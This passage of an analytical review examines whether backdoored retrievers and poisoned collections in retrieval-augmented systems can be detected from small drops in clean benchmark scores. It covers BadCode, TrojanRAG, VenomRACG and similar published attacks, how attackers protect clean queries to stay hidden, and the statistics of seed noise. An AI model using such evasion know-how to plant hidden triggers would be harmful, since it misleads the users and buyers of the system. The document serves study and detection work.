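| Same, 25 targets | Contriever, HotpotQA, nDCG@100 | 52.89 | 48.25 | 4.64 | 95% |
| BadCode, original paper | Average of two code retrievers, MRR | 92.77 | 92.33 | 0.44 | 1.6% |
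| BadCode, rerun by Li and colleagues | CodeBERT, trigger "file", MRR | 61.4 | 54.3 | 7.1 | 2.3% |
| VenomRACG | CodeBERT, trigger "get", MRR | 61.4 | 66.9 | −5.5 | 38.6% |

The drop in clean scores is a poor indicator of how well an attack works. The attack with the largest drop in the table succeeded on 2.3% of triggered queries. Among the five DPR tests, the attack worked best on SQuAD, where the clean score rose, and worst on CuratedTREC, where it fell by a point.

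### What makes the clean drop larger

The size of the change depends mostly on whether the attacker tries to protect clean queries. Dai and colleagues tested a crude version of their attack that trains the retriever to place the targeted question next to the planted instruction, without keeping other queries where they were. Recall@100 fell by 32 to 77 points on seven BEIR datasets, including a drop from 93.6 to 16.5 on FEVER. In another version, they kept the full method's auxiliary network but removed the limit on how far the targeted question's vector may move, and recall fell by 31 to 67 points. Any benchmark run would expose these two versions, but with the full method, no dataset lost more than 1.13 points.

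Liu and colleagues found the same thing on a smaller scale. After editing the weights, they adjust them again to restore the original behaviour on a sample of ordinary queries. This repair works like the clean loss from the previous section, but is applied after the attack instead of during it. For Qwen3 on Natural Questions, it reduced the change on untargeted queries from 0.0747 to 0.0024 passages per query. When they left the ordinary queries out of the repair, the change was still 0.0740. The repair barely weakened the attack, with the average number of malicious passages in the top 5 falling from 5.00 to 4.93.

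This may be why Liu and colleagues could target 100 questions with small side effects, while Dai and colleagues' retriever lost several points on HotpotQA with 25. The two studies use different retrievers and scores, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it means a small drop can't rule out a large number of targets.

Changing more weights than necessary also tends to do damage. Liu and colleagues compared their edit, which changed 1.58% of the weights in Qwen3, with LoRA, a common form of lightweight fine-tuning that affected 14.78%. For BGE-M3 on Natural Questions, LoRA changed the number of correct passages in the top 5 by 0.44 per query, about 22 times as much as their method. But MEMIT, an older editing technique that makes a single update for all the targets, disturbed BGE-M3 less than their full method on both Natural Questions (0.0077 against 0.0201) and MS MARCO (0.0093 against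 0.0170). On Qwen3, the full method caused less disturbance on both datasets.

The drop in ranking scores also depends on the retriever. Dai and colleagues applied their edit to two more models and tested them on Natural Questions. SimCSE lost 0.24 points of nDCG@100, about the same as Contriever, while GTE lost 2.56. In both models, the instruction reached the top 5 every time. GTE was a much better retriever before the edit, scoring 45.41 to SimCSE's 12.65. Two models aren't enough to show that better retrievers lose more, but the small drops measured on Contriever may not carry over to current models.

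A larger share of poisoned training pairs gives the attack more weight, and at 50% it counts as much as honest training. Clean scores should therefore suffer more at higher shares. Long and colleagues tested shares from 5% to 50% and found that attack success was highest at 50%, although it didn't climb steadily between 15% and 30%. They warn that poisoning so much of the data is easy to detect.

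The victim's own training choices can matter as much as the attacker's. The wrong passages in contrastive training may be the correct passages for other questions in the same training batch, or "hard negatives", which a keyword search picks because they resemble the question. Long and colleagues varied the mixture on WebQuestions:

| Wrong passages used in training | Top-5 accuracy, clean queries | Attack success, top 5 |
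|---|---|---|
| 127 from the batch | 51.13 | 3.45% |
| 127 from the batch, 128 hard | 59.74 | 12.50% |
| 63 from the batch, 64 hard | 60.93 | 10.33% |
| Same, with poisoned examples removed from the wrong passages | 57.97 | 50.10% |
| 128 hard | 60.24 | 59.94% |

The score of 51.13 is about eight points below the clean reference's 59.50, but without a clean reference for each row, we can't tell how much of that gap comes from the backdoor. Long and colleagues trained the reference with the mixture of 127 and 128, and a clean retriever trained without hard negatives would probably score lower too.

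The last two rows are more informative. When other poisoned examples serve as wrong passages, training pushes ungrammatical texts apart, which works against the trigger. Removing these wrong passages raised attack success from 10.33% to 50.10% and lowered clean accuracy by about three points. With hard negatives only, the attack succeeded on 59.94% of triggered queries, and top-5 accuracy was still 0.74 points above the clean reference. A buyer who looked at top-5 accuracy would see nothing wrong with this retriever, the most heavily compromised in the table. It also returned planted passages for many clean queries, but top-5 accuracy does not measure that.

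An attacker can strengthen an attack without changing the retriever's weights, for example by planting more snippets. When Li and colleagues raised the number of planted snippets from 1 to 100, the share of triggered queries with a vulnerable snippet in the top 10 rose from 18.80% to 92.26%, while MRR on clean queries fell from 0.658 to 0.656.

### Why a score can rise after tampering

Backdoored retrievers are often compared with the original model when they should be compared with one fine-tuned on clean data. Clop and Teglia's backdoored retrievers beat the original GTE-large by seven points of precision@5 on NFCorpus, but so did the one they fine-tuned on clean data. The poisoned dataset also contained many good training examples, and the backdoored retrievers learned from them. A comparison with only the original model would have made the backdoor look like an improvement.

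Dai and colleagues trained a retriever on Natural Questions with TrojanRAG, an attack by Cheng and colleagues that uses rare tokens or everyday phrases as triggers, and compared it with the original Contriever. nDCG@100 rose by 7.18 points on Natural Questions, from 33.32 to 40.50, and fell by 4.17 on HotpotQA and 3.54 on MS MARCO. They argue that these shifts make the poisoned retriever distinguishable from a clean one. But fine-tuning on clean Natural Questions data might also raise scores on that dataset and lower them on others. Separating the two effects would require a Contriever trained on the same data without the poison.

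VenomRACG is harder to explain, because Li and colleagues did train a clean retriever on the same dataset. They suggest that their poisoned examples force the retriever to separate triggered from clean queries more sharply, which slightly helps clean queries. That is possible, but fourteen of the fifteen backdoored retrievers they report scored higher than the clean one. Nine of the fifteen came from their own attack, three from BadCode and three from an older attack called DeadCode, which inserts useless code as its marker and has no special method for sharpening that separation. Since nearly all the backdoored retrievers scored higher, whatever the attack, the clean one may have had an unlucky training run.

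The scores for the clean and backdoored retrievers may also come from slightly different queries. Li and colleagues compute a backdoored retriever's MRR on the queries that lack its trigger word, so the set varies with the word, but they give a single score for the clean retriever. They call the scores statistically indistinguishable, which is a strong claim for a gap of 5.5 points.

A higher score than expected should not reassure a buyer. In the scenario Li and colleagues consider, the attacker publishes the backdoored retriever as an enhanced version of a well-known model, and a score a few points above the original's would help persuade people to use it.

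### The researchers who report the drops also designed the attacks

Nearly all of these measurements come from researchers who are proposing an attack and want to show that it is hard to notice. They have a reason to choose settings where clean scores drop little and to describe the drop generously, as with the "comparable" Contriever scores and the HotpotQA losses above. They also have a reason to make older attacks look worse than their own.

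Reported results for the BadCode attack differ widely. With the trigger "file" on a CodeBERT retriever, *Backdooring Neural Code Search* reports that MRR fell from 0.9201 to 0.9160, or 0.41 points. Li and colleagues, who say they used the best settings from the original paper, found a fall of 7.1 points. Both results could be correct. The clean score was 0.92 in the original paper and 0.61 in Li and colleagues' test, which suggests that their test was much harder, probably because the retriever had to pick the right snippet out of many more candidates. An easy test can hide damage, since a slightly worse retriever can still rank the right answer first when there are few other candidates.

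The published drops in ranking scores are probably close to the smallest each method can achieve, rather than typical of backdoors in general. They would be misleading as a guide to how many careless attackers a benchmark would catch. They are about right for a buyer worried about a competent attacker, who would choose the settings as carefully as the researchers did.

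## Could anyone tell such a drop from ordinary variation?

Usually no one could, because a drop of a point or two can arise from the choice of test queries, and fine-tuning without a backdoor can change a score by as much. An organisation that has a clean copy of the retriever can measure a one-point drop with several thousand test queries, but it still can't tell what caused the drop. Someone who downloads a retriever often has no clean copy to compare it with.

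### The choice of test queries

A benchmark's queries are a sample of the queries people might ask, and a different sample would give the same retriever a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of these chance differences. For top-k accuracy, where each query is a success or a failure, a retriever with accuracy $a$ on $n$ queries has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

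Long and colleagues measured a drop on Natural Questions from 68.50 to 67.37. Their test set has about 3,600 queries, so the standard errors of the two scores are 0.77 and 0.78 points. If we treat the two runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.77^2 + 0.78^2}$, or 1.10 points. The drop of 1.13 points is then about one standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time.

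The runs are not independent, though, because both retrievers answered the same queries. Many queries are easy for both or hard for both, and these add nothing to the difference. A paired comparison looks at each query in turn, so only the queries whose outcome changes matter. If a share $c$ of the queries changes outcome and the drop is $\delta$, then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{c-\delta^2}{n}}$$

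Long and colleagues don't report $c$, so the 10% used here is an assumption. At that rate, 360 queries changed outcome, and a net loss of about 41 means the backdoored retriever lost about 200 and gained about 160. The standard error falls to 0.53 points, which makes the drop about 2.1 standard errors. That is just significant by the usual convention, which requires more than 1.96 standard errors because chance alone produces a gap that large only 5% of the time.

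It might easily not have done. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. With 3,600 queries and $c$ at 10%, a real drop of one point would reach significance slightly less than half the time. The number of queries needed for 80% power is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(c-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

where 0.84 is the value that corresponds to 80%. For a one-point drop this comes to about 7,800 queries, more than twice the size of the Natural Questions test set. The result depends heavily on the assumed $c$:

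| Assumed share of queries that change outcome | Standard error with 3,600 queries | The 1.13-point drop in standard errors | Queries needed to detect a one-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.37 points | 3.0 | 3,900 |
| 10% | 0.53 points | 2.1 | 7,800 |
| 20% | 0.75 points | 1.5 | 15,700 |
| Runs treated as independent | 1.10 points | 1.0 | 34,000 |

Halving the drop quadruples the number of queries needed to detect it, so a half-point drop needs about 31,000 at 10%. Small test sets are of little use because they can detect only larger drops. With CuratedTREC's roughly 700 questions, a drop must exceed three points to have an 80% chance of reaching significance under the same assumption.

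Pooling several test sets gives more queries but can also hide the drop. The five test sets that Long and colleagues used contain about 28,200 queries. The backdoored retriever lost about 48 correct results on Natural Questions and CuratedTREC but gained about 132 on the other three, so its pooled score is 0.3 points higher than the clean retriever's.

### Which significance test to use

Ranking scores such as nDCG@10 can take many values for each query, so the formula for successes and failures doesn't apply. The usual choice is the paired t-test. For each query, the tester subtracts the suspect's score from the clean reference's score, then computes

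$$t = \frac{\bar{D}}{s_D/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar{D}$ is the mean of these differences and $s_D$ is their standard deviation. In the worked example, $\bar{D}$ is 0.0113, $s_D$ is 0.316 and $\sqrt{n}$ is 60, so $t$ is again about 2.1.

Researchers had long disagreed about whether the t-test suits retrieval scores, which don't follow the bell curve it assumes. Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019), in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, settled much of the argument. They simulated pairs of search systems with known true differences on test sets of 25, 50 and 100 queries, and computed more than 500 million p-values. The t-test gave false alarms at the rate it should, as did the permutation test, which randomly swaps the two systems' scores on each query to see how large a gap chance produces. They recommend the t-test for its simplicity, and advise against the Wilcoxon, sign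 and bootstrap-shift tests.

Running many tests also makes a false positive more likely. Comparing two equally good retrievers on 13 BEIR datasets, at the 5% level each time, gives about a 49% chance of at least one significant difference if the tests are independent. To guard against this, *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter 1% level and a Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests. Dividing the usual 5% among the five datasets in Long and colleagues' experiment gives a threshold of 1% for each. The Natural Questions drop has a p-value of about 3% under the 10% assumption, so it would no longer be significant.

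### Training the same retriever twice

A significance test of this kind accounts only for variation from the choice of queries. Training adds more variation because it involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so two runs that differ only in their seeds produce different retrievers.

Hofstätter, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Teaching an Effective Dense Retriever with Balanced Topic Aware Sampling*, trained a dense retriever five times with identical data and settings, changing only the random sampling order. On 6,980 MS MARCO queries, the standard deviation of MRR@10 was 0.1 points. On two TREC test sets with 43 and 53 queries, the standard deviations of nDCG@10 were 0.4 and 0.8 points. On the 53-query set, one run scored 70.1 and two others scored 68.4 and 67.9. Paired t-tests found both gaps significant at the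 5% level, although none of the retrievers had a backdoor.

Other repeated runs give similar figures. *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.12 points over three seeds for a patent-search model. In *Why Advanced Encoders Lag on Sparse Retrieval?*, Geng and Yang (2026) used five seeds to train a sparse retriever, which represents a text by weighted words instead of a dense vector. In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a reranker four times and treated differences smaller than the variation between those runs as noise.

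| Study | Repeated runs | Test | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstätter and colleagues | 5 dense retrievers | MS MARCO, MRR@10 | 0.1 points |
| Same | Same | TREC 2020, 53 queries, nDCG@10 | 0.8 points |
| *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* | 3 dense retrievers | Patent search, nDCG@10 | 0.12 points |
| Geng and Yang | 5 sparse retrievers | BEIR average, nDCG@10 | 0.04 points |
| Same | Same | TREC 2019, 43 queries, nDCG@10 | 0.69 points |
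| Lin and colleagues | 4 rerankers | Average over collections, nDCG@10 | 0.1 points |

Averages over large test sets vary between seeds by much less than one point, though scores on single datasets vary more. In *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026), a second seed changed a visual-document retriever's overall average by 0.09 points, but its score on one subset by 0.32.

In *MultiContrievers*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained 25 copies of Contriever, each from a version of the language model BERT that had been trained with a different seed. This changes the model more than reshuffling the fine-tuning data does, and the scores varied much more widely. Twenty of the copies beat the original Contriever on the argument-retrieval dataset ArguAna, by up to 6.3 points of nDCG@10, though slight differences between their BERT models and the original BERT may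 explain part of that gap. The ranking of the copies also changed from one dataset to the next, and the copy that did best on Natural Questions did worst on FiQA, a set of financial questions.

The copy with seed 13 had a normal loss curve and reached the same training accuracy as the others, but it scored between 2 and 20 on every BEIR dataset. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues repeated its training with the same seed and twice with new data orders. It failed each time, and they never found out why. A buyer who saw scores that low might well suspect sabotage.

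Seed variation can be much larger in other kinds of model. Yuan and Zobel (2025) fine-tuned transformer models on three text-classification tasks with 100 seeds each in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*. The standard deviation of F1 across seeds exceeded 7.5 points in 9 of 11 cases, while resampling the test set mostly gave about 1.5 points or less. Some of their models were barely better than guessing, so these figures probably exaggerate the problem for a well-trained retriever. But they make it unsafe to assume seed noise is negligible without measuring it.

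Long and colleagues report one score for each setting, so we don't know how much their results vary between training seeds. Suppose the true accuracy of their DPR model varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The difference between two retrievers would then vary with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.3$, or 0.42 points. Combining this with the paired standard error of 0.53 gives a total of 0.68 points, which makes the drop 1.7 standard errors instead of 2.1.

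### Honest fine-tuning moves scores further

Developers rarely use the same training recipe for two releases. They add data, change the batch size or choose different wrong passages for contrastive training, and each change can move a score by more than a new seed does. *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* fine-tuned one base model with two recipes, neither of which added a backdoor, and they scored 17.96 and 16.87 on nDCG@10. The 1.09-point gap is about eight times the variation between seeds and about the same size as the drop on Natural Questions.

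Changes to the training recipe can also raise some scores and lower others, as backdoors do. When Karpukhin, Oguz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, trained the original DPR on several question sets instead of one, accuracy rose sharply on CuratedTREC and modestly on Natural Questions and WebQuestions, but fell slightly on TriviaQA. Differences in computing resources can have an even larger effect. Hofstätter and colleagues cite published scores for RocketQA, another dense retriever, whose MRR@10 on MS MARCO was 36.4 with a batch size of 4,000 and 30.9 with a batch size of 128. That 5.5-point loss, which a smaller graphics card alone could explain, is larger than nearly all the clean drops that attackers have reported.

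### Who has a clean reference?

An organisation that trained its own retriever, kept a copy, and later received a modified version from a contractor can run both versions on every query for which it has relevance judgements. It can then save the result for each query and apply the paired test. If it has the recipe, it can also retrain the clean model several times to see how far the score moves without tampering. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language-model fine-tuning, recommends this kind of control and found that variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variation. The computation required depends on how much of the training the organisation has to repeat. The 25 Contriever copies took an average of 2.5 days each on 32 graphics processors, though fine-tuning an existing retriever takes far less.

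The victim of poisoned training data is worse off. It trained the retriever itself but has no clean version to compare against unless it kept a model from before the bad data arrived.

Someone who downloads a retriever usually has only the publisher's reported score for comparison. A malicious publisher would have measured that score on the backdoored weights, so rerunning the benchmark would compare the backdoored model with itself. A perfect match would show only that the download performs as reported. The paired test doesn't help, because both runs use the same queries and weights.

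A mismatch with the published scores would be more informative if someone had replaced the file after an honest publisher tested it. Even then, small gaps can arise without tampering. Ma and colleagues ran the published DPR weights with their own search code and compared ten accuracy scores with the originals. Nine differed, by up to 0.5 points. The single-question edit by Dai and colleagues lowered nDCG@100 by less than that, so the drop from such a swap could be mistaken for a difference between two search programs.

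Larger mismatches are also common. Chung and colleagues found many when they replaced the self-reported scores on the MTEB leaderboard with verified ones. Some models expect a short prefix such as "query:" before each text, some need a different instruction for each task, and some don't scale their vectors to a standard length. The BGE models scored much lower than their publishers had reported until the MTEB software supported their prefixes.

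The downloader could look elsewhere for a clean model to compare against. If the uploader claims the file is an exact copy of a public model, the downloader can compare it with the original. If the uploader claims it is an improved version, the right comparison is with a cleanly fine-tuned one. Xu and colleagues made such a version of Contriever before they added their backdoor, but a real attacker who worked this way would have no reason to publish it. A downloader who tried to recreate it would need the same data and recipe, because different ones would change the scores by as much as the drop in question.

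### A significant drop doesn't identify a backdoor

Even with a suitable reference and plenty of queries, a significant result shows only that the suspect retrieves less well than the reference on queries like these. An unlucky seed, a smaller batch, a new dataset or a missing prefix would give the same result.

Backdoors are also probably much rarer than these harmless causes. Suppose there are 10,000 downloadable retrievers, of which 10 have a backdoor, and a test flags 80% of the backdoored ones and 5% of the others. It would flag 8 backdoored retrievers and about 500 others, so fewer than 2% of the flagged models would have a backdoor. These rates are invented, and 5% is optimistic because it assumes that models without a backdoor are as good as the reference, when many are slightly worse. A larger test set would produce more false alarms, because it makes smaller harmless differences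 statistically significant.

A tampered model that scores higher than its reference passes any test that looks only for drops, however many queries the tester uses. Long and colleagues' backdoored DPR would have passed on SQuAD for this reason. A tester could flag significant rises as well, but would then also flag nearly every retriever that someone had successfully improved.

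## Does answer accuracy on clean questions give the backdoor away?

Answer accuracy on clean questions rarely gives the backdoor away. In published tests, most backdoored retrievers change it by less than three points, and sometimes the change is an increase. Ranking scores depend only on the retriever and the collection, but answer accuracy also depends on a language model, which may answer correctly from its training data, be unaffected by a bad passage, or give a different answer on the next run. Even a large change is hard to interpret. One backdoored retriever lowered one language model's score by 11 points and raised another's by 7.

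### What the language model hides

Language models can answer many benchmark questions from memory. *PAIRS* (2025) describes a question-answering system that skips retrieval when the model seems able to answer alone. On those questions, exact match was consistently high without passages, and sometimes higher than with them. Xu and colleagues' attack with the Pavia Cathedral article is consistent with this. On triggered TriviaQA questions, the article ranked first in nearly every search, yet the agent still got 43% of the answers exactly right, down from 65%. It may have answered those questions from memory, or found the answers in the other two passages that each search returned.

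Models also ignore some of what they are given. In *DOTRAG* (2026), a language model listed the answers it found in retrieved material. The lists had a much higher F1 than the raw material because the model left out irrelevant items, though it also left out some correct ones. *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* (2025) tested Llama-3-8B on 43 search questions. Giving the model five passages that human judges had marked relevant improved its answers by 12% over giving it none, while giving it five marked irrelevant made them only 0.6% worse. On another 54 questions, the figures were 15% and 1.5%. The study scored answers by their similarity to relevant passages, a lenient measure that may understate the harm. Across individual questions, it found only a small positive correlation between nDCG and the improvement in the answer, and the correlation weakened as the number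 of passages grew.

A simple model gives a sense of how much this hides. Suppose the language model answers a share $m$ of the questions correctly whatever the retriever returns. On the rest, it answers correctly with probability $u$ if the right passage is in the top k, and never otherwise. Then

$$\text{answer accuracy} = m + (1-m)\times u\times\text{top-}k\text{ accuracy}$$

and a drop of $d$ in top-k accuracy lowers answer accuracy by $(1-m)\,u\,d$. With $m$ at 40% and $u$ at 70%, a two-point drop in retrieval becomes a drop of 0.84 points in the answers. By the earlier formula for statistical power, a tester would need about 2.4 times as many questions to detect it, even if the share of questions that change outcome shrinks in the same proportion.

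Answer accuracy reveals retrieval failures better on harder questions. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared several agents on the same 830 difficult questions. On 366 of these, some agents retrieved the necessary evidence and others did not. Agents that retrieved it answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that did not. The agents could rarely answer these questions from memory, so on a test set of this kind, most of a retriever's losses would show up in answer accuracy. The test would still miss a backdoor that leaves clean retrieval intact.

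Answers also vary between runs of the same system. Testers usually set the temperature, which controls randomness in the model's choice of words, to 0, but some variation remains. *MemCode* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, ran the same 1,540-question evaluation six times at temperature 0, and the highest and lowest scores differed by 0.84 percentage points, or 13 questions. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs and concluded that the small improvements many papers report from a single run often fall within this variation.

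Before comparing two retrievers, an evaluator can measure how often outcomes change when the retriever stays the same. *RE-Searcher* (2025) ran each of its search agents twice on 3,197 questions and counted the questions that an agent got right in only one run. Dividing that count by the total number of questions gives the rate. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this noise, and *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) used up to 64 runs per question. But averaging doesn't reduce the noise from the choice of questions.

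### One retriever, four language models

Cheng and colleagues tested TrojanRAG with four language models of similar size: Vicuna, LLaMA-2, ChatGLM and Gemma. Each model read the top five passages from the same retriever, DPR. The study scores answers in two ways. The keyword matching rate is the average, over all questions, of

$$\frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence of answer and reference}}{\text{length of the reference}}$$

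where a common subsequence is a series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. The exact matching rate is the share of answers that contain the reference answer word for word. If the reference is "Lake Victoria", the answer "Lake Victoria in Uganda" scores 1 on both, although its exact match was 0 in the earlier example. "Lake Tanganyika" scores 0.5 and 0. Neither rate penalises extra words, so a rambling answer that mentions the right name among several wrong ones gets full marks.

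The table shows how many points the exact matching rate on clean questions changed when the backdoored system replaced the clean one. The task in SST-2 is to classify a sentence as positive or negative, and the task in AGNews is to identify the topic of a news story.

| Trigger type | Language model | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | SST-2 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
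| Rare tokens | Vicuna | −2.70 | −0.74 | −0.68 | +1.15 | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Rare tokens | LLaMA-2 | −4.02 | +0.04 | +1.84 | −0.57 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Rare tokens | ChatGLM | −3.15 | +0.79 | +2.19 | −0.52 | −11.28 | +0.77 |
| Rare tokens | Gemma | −1.15 | +0.35 | +0.88 | +0.24 | +7.41 | −0.76 |
| Everyday phrases | Vicuna | +1.79 | −2.13 | +1.01 | +1.46 | −0.39 | −1.71 |
| Everyday phrases | LLaMA-2 | +0.72 | −3.60 | +1.74 | −0.75 | −0.77 | +3.00 |
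| Everyday phrases | ChatGLM | +2.13 | −2.52 | +2.71 | −0.43 | −0.33 | +0.51 |
| Everyday phrases | Gemma | −6.16 | −2.01 | +1.00 | +1.69 | 0 | −0.08 |

Cheng and colleagues say that TrojanRAG gives "the same performance as a clean RAG" and even improves some tasks. That is about right on average, but wrong for particular combinations. Of the 48 scores compared, 25 fell and 22 rose. The mean change was a fall of 0.3 points, and 34 of the changes were no larger than two points. But with the rare-token backdoor, ChatGLM's exact matching rate on SST-2 fell from 97.14 to 85.86, and its keyword matching rate fell from 99.54 to 95.19. A buyer who used ChatGLM for this task would probably notice the drop.

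A buyer who used Gemma would see an improvement, with the exact matching rate on the same task rising from 86.21 to 93.62. Vicuna and LLaMA-2 hardly changed. Since all four models used the same retriever, these differences must depend largely on how each model handled the passages, so they are weak evidence of whether the retriever got worse.

Smaller changes that all four models share are better evidence. With the rare-token backdoor, every model lost between 1.15 and 4.02 points on Natural Questions. With the everyday-phrase backdoor, every model lost between 2.01 and 3.60 points on WebQuestions. A slightly worse retriever would cause losses like these, so a tester with a clean reference could run both retrievers with several language models and look for changes in the same direction. But the shared changes can also be improvements. On HotpotQA, all four models scored at least a point higher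 with the everyday-phrase backdoor.

Vicuna and LLaMA-2 have identical clean scores on MS MARCO, 64.50 for keyword matching and 9.90 for exact matching. Two different models are unlikely to tie on both measures to two decimal places, so one model's scores were probably copied from the other's by mistake, and LLaMA-2's apparent losses on that dataset may not be real.

Retrievers without backdoors produce similar reversals. *Agentic-R* (2026), which trains a retriever for search agents, tested several backdoor-free retrievers with three agents. Replacing E5, a widely used open embedding model, with the REPLUG retriever raised exact match on HotpotQA by 0.95 points with one agent and lowered it by 2.88 points with another.

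### Clean questions over a poisoned collection

Xue and colleagues plant ten passages in the collection without changing the retriever. In one version of the attack, the passages claim that all the context is private information, so the language model refuses to answer. On clean questions, GPT-4 answered 92.6% correctly on Natural Questions, 91.6% on MS MARCO and 87.0% on SQuAD, and it almost never refused. On triggered questions, its accuracy fell to between 19% and 23%. LLaMA-2's accuracy fell from 64–76% on clean questions to 5–6% on triggered ones, and Claude 3's fell from 87–95% to below 1%.

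These figures show that the attack affects triggered questions differently from clean ones, but not whether it lowers accuracy on clean questions, because Xue and colleagues don't report that accuracy for an unpoisoned collection. They test an unpoisoned collection for their other attack, which makes answers more hostile, but only with questions on the trigger topics.

Apart from run-to-run variation, accuracy on clean questions can't fall by more than the false-trigger rate, because the language model reads exactly what it would have read without the attack when no planted passage reaches the top k. With Contriever and ten passages per question, that rate was 0.43% on Natural Questions, 0.12% on MS MARCO and 0.54% on SQuAD, so the drop is at most about half a percentage point. Run-to-run variation alone was larger than that in *MemCode*.

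### When an agent searches repeatedly

A search agent reads the results of one search before deciding whether to search again, so a small fault in the retriever could build up over several rounds. Xu and colleagues tested this with an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, using 1,000 questions per dataset. Their untargeted attack buries useful evidence when the question contains the trigger. They made twelve comparisons, covering two datasets, two retrievers and three triggers. On clean questions, F1 rose in six and fell in six, and the largest change was a rise of 1.92 points. With the same backdoored retrievers, F1 was 18.8 to 30.9 points lower on triggered questions than on clean ones.

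Their targeted attack, which promotes the Pavia Cathedral article, left a more consistent trace:

| Dataset and retriever | F1, unmodified | F1, backdoored, clean | F1, backdoored, triggered | Searches, unmodified | Searches, backdoored, clean | Searches, backdoored, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, E5 | 59.41 | 57.04 | 28.07 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 3.00 |
| HotpotQA, Contriever | 56.87 | 56.59 | 26.49 | 2.19 | 2.23 | 3.11 |
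| TriviaQA, E5 | 72.42 | 71.15 | 48.67 | 1.48 | 1.58 | 2.50 |
| TriviaQA, Contriever | 71.99 | 71.47 | 46.30 | 1.57 | 1.61 | 2.56 |

F1 on clean questions fell in all four cases, by 0.28 to 2.37 points. Exact match also fell in all four, by as much as 2.60 points for E5 on HotpotQA. Assuming that 15% of the answers changed between right and wrong, the standard error is 1.2 points, so that largest drop is 2.1 standard errors. This would pass an ordinary significance test, but not one corrected for four comparisons, which requires about 2.5 standard errors.

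The reference score also varies between experiments. The unmodified E5 scored 55.51 on HotpotQA in the untargeted experiment, 3.9 points lower than in the targeted one, and Contriever scored 5.9 points lower. Neither model had changed, and both gaps are much larger than the variation in *MemCode*, so the most likely cause is a difference in test set-up. Xu and colleagues varied the set-up elsewhere in the study. The agent could search at most three times in one experiment, at most five in another, and without limit in a third, and one set of results comes from an index that stored the vectors at lower precision. A different sample of 1,000 questions could also explain the gaps. The results don't show which of these was responsible.

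The backdoored E5 scored an F1 of 57.04 on clean HotpotQA questions, which is 2.37 points below its proper reference but 1.53 points above the reference from the other experiment. Using the wrong reference would therefore make the drop look like a gain. The estimated drop also depends on the index. With the lower-precision index, the same targeted attack lowered clean F1 by 1.62 points on HotpotQA instead of 2.37, and by 2.69 points on TriviaQA instead of 1.27.

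Xu and colleagues also processed the targeted backdoor further to make it harder to detect. All six processed versions scored 2.4 to 4.5 points below the original E5 on clean TriviaQA questions. These are among the clearest losses in the study, but all six were measured against the same E5 score, so an unusually good run of the original would exaggerate every loss. On HotpotQA, one of the six scored higher than the original.

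### Searches, tokens and waiting time

Unlike accuracy, the number of searches can be measured without knowing the right answers, so an operator could count searches on real users' questions. In the targeted attack, the count rose on clean questions in all four cases, by 2% to 7%. Assuming again, this time that the difference in searches per question has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error over 1,000 questions is 0.03. The two rises with E5 (0.09 and 0.10) would then be about three standard errors, and the two with Contriever (both 0.04) just over one. With a clean reference, the count might detect the E5 backdoor at least as easily as exact match does.

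Another of Xu and colleagues' attacks targets cost directly, training the retriever to return passages that keep the agent searching. They built a low, a medium and a high version. The table compares each with the unmodified retriever on clean questions:

| Version | Dataset | F1 | Searches | Tokens | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | HotpotQA | −1.24 points | +0.3% | +0.3% | −3.2% |
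| Low | TriviaQA | −1.77 points | +3.6% | +3.0% | −1.1% |
| Medium | HotpotQA | −1.66 points | +2.5% | +1.9% | −11.7% |
| Medium | TriviaQA | −1.56 points | +1.2% | +0.8% | −6.7% |
| High | HotpotQA | −2.57 points | +3.9% | +3.1% | −8.5% |
| High | TriviaQA | −1.01 points | +3.3% | +2.1% | −11.2% |

Waiting time is the worst of these signals. All three backdoored retrievers seemed faster than the clean one on clean questions from both datasets, even though the agent searched slightly more and read slightly more text. Xu and colleagues timed many questions running at once, so the differences probably reflect the load on the computers. Tokens, the usual basis for billing, rose by at most 3.1% on these questions. On triggered questions, which a clean test set doesn't include, the high version increased searches by 78–88%, tokens by 81–87% and waiting time by 80–126% compared with clean questions.

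Honest retrievers differ by more than the rises in these tables. The retriever in *Agentic-R* reduced average searches by about 10% on HotpotQA and 15% on TriviaQA compared with REPLUG. *Am I on the Right Track?* (Tian, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested two search agents, each with three honest retrieval systems, on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions. One agent averaged 2.52 searches with BM25 (a traditional keyword method), 2.19 when a reranker reordered BM25's results, and 2.00 with E5. Its F1 scores were 41.9, 47.1 and 56.9, respectively.

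In that case the search count mostly repeated what accuracy already showed, and sometimes it shows less. The other agent averaged nearly the same number of searches with the reranker (2.03) as with E5 (1.99), although its F1 was 8.7 points higher with E5. Across individual questions, Tian and colleagues found that more searches were only weakly correlated with worse answers (−0.11 to −0.32). An operator who sees searches rise 4% after replacing a retriever therefore has reason to look for a cause, but a slightly worse retriever with no backdoor could explain the rise.

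## What do the passages retrieved for clean queries show?

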